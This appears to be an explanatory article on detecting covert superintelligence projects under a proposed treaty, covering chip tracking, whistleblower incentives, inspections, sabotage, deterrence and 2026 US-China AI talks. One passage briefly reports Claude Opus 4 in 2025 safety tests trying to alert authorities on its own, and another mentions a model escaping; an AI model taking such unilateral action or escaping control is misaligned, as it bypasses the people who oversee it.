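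Chip records put a rough upper limit on the size of a secret project. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Many of those probably belong to small companies that nobody has asked, not to anyone hiding them. A single site with a million chips would need about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, so anyone hiding that many would have to split them among several sites.

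Still, record-keeping would have to be almost perfect to rule out a dangerous project. If investigators traced 99.9 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, about 20,000 would be missing, enough for two clusters of 10,000. Smuggling makes chips harder to trace, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

There is much less published work on how soon anyone would notice a covert project. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to locate large data centres within days or weeks, but these times are planned, not measured. Each deadline roughly matches the time the smallest cluster in its group would need to reach the ceiling, and the larger clusters would be much faster. Inspectors would have ten days to find a cluster of 9,000 chips, but it could finish a forbidden run in 31 hours. It would need over four months to match the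 largest runs of 2025, which gives investigators a more realistic chance of finding it.

If governments tracked every newly made chip, the hidden stock could only shrink as chips wore out. But better algorithms would make the remaining chips more useful. If each year a fifth of the hidden chips failed and algorithmic efficiency tripled, the project's effective computing power would still grow 2.4 times a year. At the same rate of progress, work that takes 10,000 chips now would take 1,000 in about two years, and satellite images would no longer be much help in finding the project. This is why *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that an agreement would fail at finding hidden chips before it failed at monitoring known chips or tracking new ones.

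### Rewards and asylum for insiders

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find a covert project, because people who work on one know where it is. His model for rewarding them is the scheme run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. It pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties the commission collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. This formula wouldn't work for a secret government project, because the government wouldn't fine itself, but other countries could offer a fixed sum instead. Scher and colleagues mention payment only as an option, since some governments may see it as bribing their citizens to betray them.

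Under the MIRI draft, member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, provide travel documents and arrange a safe route out. Secrecy clauses in employment contracts would not apply to reports of violations, and punishing a whistleblower would itself violate the agreement. The asylum offer has American precedents. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and in 1992 Congress offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists and other specialists.

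Asylum helps only people who can leave their country and avoid being brought back. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant, described its weapons work to a British newspaper. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome, kidnapped him and took him to Israel, where he spent 18 years in prison. A government running a covert AI project could also take the staff's passports, or let them travel only if their families stayed behind.

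### How many people can keep a secret?

Suppose a project has 20 members, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The probability that the project stays secret is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. If each member has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, that probability falls to 12 per cent. The next table gives the results for other team sizes.

| Members | Stays secret if each reports with probability 5% | If 10% |
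|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 12% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% |

These figures assume that investigators believe every report. If they acted on only half of them, the 20-member project would stay secret 60 per cent of the time instead of 36.

Assuming independence also overstates the chance of detection, because a careful leader would choose loyal people. Suppose half of all leaders recruit members who each have only a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project, and the other half recruit members who each have a 9 per cent chance. The average is still 5 per cent, but 48 per cent of the projects now stay secret. The best-run projects, which are presumably also the most dangerous, stay secret 82 per cent of the time.

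Nobody knows how likely a real member of a secret project would be to report it. The Soviet biological weapons programme went 17 years without a defector, which suggests the chance can be tiny in a police state. Members of an AI project might be more willing to report it if they believed they were helping to build something that could kill their children. Scher and colleagues rely on this when they argue that an agreement would come into force only if worry about AI were widespread, and that worried people report violations.

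Automation weakens this approach because it leaves fewer people who could report the project. If AI systems replaced 15 of the 20 members, the chance that the project stays secret would rise from 36 to 77 per cent. To bring it back to 36 per cent, each of the remaining five would have to be about 19 per cent likely to report. If AI systems did all the research, the project would need only chips, as Scher notes, and investigators would have little else to look for.

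A secret project would still need people to install the cooling, replace broken servers and deliver the chips, and Baker and colleagues note that a project scattered over many small sites would need a lot of accomplices. But an electrician can wire a server room without knowing what it is for. The AI models might also report the project. In safety tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to alert the authorities to apparent crimes. The operators could presumably train a model not to do this or keep it off the internet.

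### Interviews and intelligence

The MIRI draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers in each other's countries. The researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent threats or bribes, but few people would reveal a state secret in front of an official from that state. UN inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq in 2002 and 2003, when many scientists refused to speak to them without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder in the room.

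Scher suggests research on better lie detectors as an additional check. The CIA and the National Security Agency already require their staff to take polygraph tests, although the US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that nobody had shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. A false positive would matter less if officials used the result only to decide whom to investigate further.

Intelligence agencies could investigate without the suspect's cooperation by intercepting messages, looking for unusual payments to rent chips or hire engineers, and recruiting informants. Police could also pose as chip dealers or as organisers of a covert project to catch people willing to join one, although Scher and colleagues think such stings would do little against a government. An academic who defied the ban on principle might be easier to find, because they might publish the results openly.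 The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material doesn't go into weapons, already searches scientific journals for similar clues.

Scher admits that AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres take up much space. Intelligence agencies also sometimes miss real weapons programmes or report ones that don't exist. American and British agencies badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme, then in 2002 told their governments that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which turned out not to exist. A country that accused a rival of hiding a data centre would have to persuade others who remember the mistake about Iraq.

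### Inspections at short notice

Someone has to check the accusation on site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused country can't refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. No member has used this right since the treaty took effect in 1997, though several have accused others of cheating.

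Governments have several plausible reasons not to request an inspection. The accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. The country under inspection can cover sensitive equipment and keep the inspectors out for up to 108 hours after they arrive. If they then find nothing, the accused country looks innocent. The possibility of an inspection might still deter cheating, but nobody can tell how much, because governments have avoided using this power for almost 30 years.

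The MIRI draft would allow faster inspections. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch it and search people and vehicles leaving it. That is too little time to remove 10,000 chips unseen, since they fill more than a thousand heavy servers, but plenty to delete a model or send a copy elsewhere. But inspectors would not need to prove what the chips had done, because an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100s would already break the rules.

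However, the draft's procedure has a serious weakness because it requires the consensus of an executive council whose initial members are the United States and China. Either could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory, whereas members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can't veto inspections of theirs. The draft also limits inspections to 20 per country per year. The world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, so inspectors could follow up good leads but couldn't search for hidden sites at random.

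### What nuclear inspectors found and missed

The IAEA has far more experience of inspection than anyone else. It monitors over 700 declared facilities with about 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. It has been less successful at finding undeclared work. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly checked the declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha in Iraq, while Iraqi scientists worked on a weapons programme in other buildings there. Governments responded in 1997 by creating stronger inspection rights that let the agency look for undeclared material in countries that choose to accept them.

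North Korea shows how little detection may achieve by itself. In 1992 the IAEA's samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. The agency demanded a special inspection the following year, based partly on American satellite images. North Korea refused, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Other discoveries depended on people outside the agency. An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Syria began building a secret reactor in about 2001, and Israeli intelligence identified it only in 2007. That six-year delay was tolerable because the reactor wasn't yet working. In the same time, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could repeat the largest AI training run of 2025 more than fifteen times.

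Inspectors looking for a secret AI project would have one advantage, because they could start from the sales records of the handful of manufacturers that make the chips. They would lack the kind of physical evidence that nuclear inspectors use, since uranium and plutonium leave traces that a laboratory can find on a cotton swab years later.

### Sanctions, sabotage and force

Under the MIRI draft, a country suspected of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the executive council decided the country had broken the rules, the council could demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. Where possible, members would try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before anything more drastic. An appeal against the United States, China or Russia would fail,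 since each has a veto there.

As a last resort, the draft allows "protective actions". A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data centre, whether or not the country concerned had signed the agreement. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and couldn't use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met these terms.

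The executive council would review each attack only afterwards. The rules as written would let a single member bomb a data centre on its own judgement but require everyone's consent for an inspection. Negotiators would surely try to change that, because a country that can't get an inspection may treat the refusal as evidence of guilt.

Scher and colleagues cite precedents for sabotage and military strikes. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm, Stuxnet, to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons at either time. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered attacking China's nuclear weapons sites before its first test, but decided against it.

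Other countries would also have little time to respond, because a government that openly abandoned the agreement could start a forbidden training run at once on chips it already had. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, which might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They chose to keep the chips because existing models are useful and need chips to run, so their plan depends on other countries responding within weeks.

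### Would the threat of sabotage be enough?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would restrain one another even without a treaty. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Schmidt used to head Google; and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a country with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that a country that lost control of one could destroy them. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop any attempt to build one. They could spy on the project, secretly sabotage its training runs, attack its power supply and finally bomb its data centres. Since every government can foresee this, none should expect to succeed. The three call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

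They think the leading AI powers are already in this situation. To make it more stable, they propose that governments tell each other which projects would provoke an attack and what form it would take, and that they build large data centres far from cities.

Critics reply that nobody knows where the red line is. A nuclear test is a single event, but AI systems improve gradually, and no single improvement seems worth a war. A treaty could make violations clear by limiting training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, but few governments would bomb another country over a run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

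Both sides would have trouble establishing who is responsible. A state could run its project through a private company, or on rented chips in a third country, and deny any connection. The victim of sabotage may not notice it, because large training runs often break down anyway. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Secret sabotage can still delay a project, but it can't deter a government that attributes the damage to faulty chips.

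Escalation is the most serious objection. If American missiles hit a Chinese data centre, or Chinese missiles hit an American one, the victim would have minutes to decide whether a larger attack was coming. The threat of sabotage also encourages governments to hide their AI projects. Iran put its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, partly to protect it from air strikes, and a government might likewise split its AI project among secret sites, leaving its rivals to threaten sites they couldn't find.

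Supporters can answer that nuclear deterrence also looked reckless and has so far prevented a nuclear war. But deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, when everyone knows what happened, whereas the sabotage strategy requires governments to judge how close a rival is to success and strike first.

Whether governments would be tempted to cheat depends heavily on what they believe about superintelligence. Suppose they value being the only one to have it at 100, being caught and stopped at −20, and mutual restraint at 10. They would then prefer to cheat if they thought rivals had less than a 75 per cent chance of stopping them. But if they also see a 10 per cent chance that their own superintelligence would kill everyone, which they value at −1,000, building it without being stopped is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −10, so they would prefer restraint even with no chance of being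 caught.

Fear of a rival can reverse that. If leaders are sure that a rival will build superintelligence anyway, they face the same 10 per cent risk of extinction and will also lose the race. If losing is worth −50, the expected value of holding back is −145, much worse than the −10 for building it themselves. These numbers are invented, but with payoffs like these, two governments that both fear superintelligence might still race to build it. Inspection is therefore probably most useful to governments that take the danger seriously, because it lets them see that a rival is holding back.

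### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese leaders don't yet talk as if they accept that reasoning. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins." SI, short for super intelligence, is his administration's term for AI in general. Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and wanted moderate safety regulations, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

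His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the most specific result the next day, saying that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. He added that this had nothing to do with the race, in which the United States "must stay ahead". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government has published a way to check it. Checking would be hard because foreign inspectors would need to see inside the other side's command systems.

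China's account was warmer but no more precise. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says that the Chinese summary included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and that the meeting produced no major breakthrough. Neither side committed to slowing AI development. At the same summit, Trump promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

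In September the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, wrote that the next exchange was due by November, but there seems to be no public report that it took place. The incident channel could matter a great deal if a training run was sabotaged or a model escaped, because one side could explain itself before the other reacted.

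Scher and colleagues describe six stages on the way to a safe superintelligence, with their full agreement as the fourth. The second stage includes secure communication between senior officials, confidential yearly reports on the location and capacity of data centres, and advance notice of major training runs. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced such reports or advance notice. The third stage includes tests of how to monitor chips.

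The US-China dispute over chips is making a future search harder. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that AI chips did not appear in China's summary of the Shenzhen meeting. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was many years behind. American sales records would not cover Chinese-made chips, so foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to count them.

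Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.
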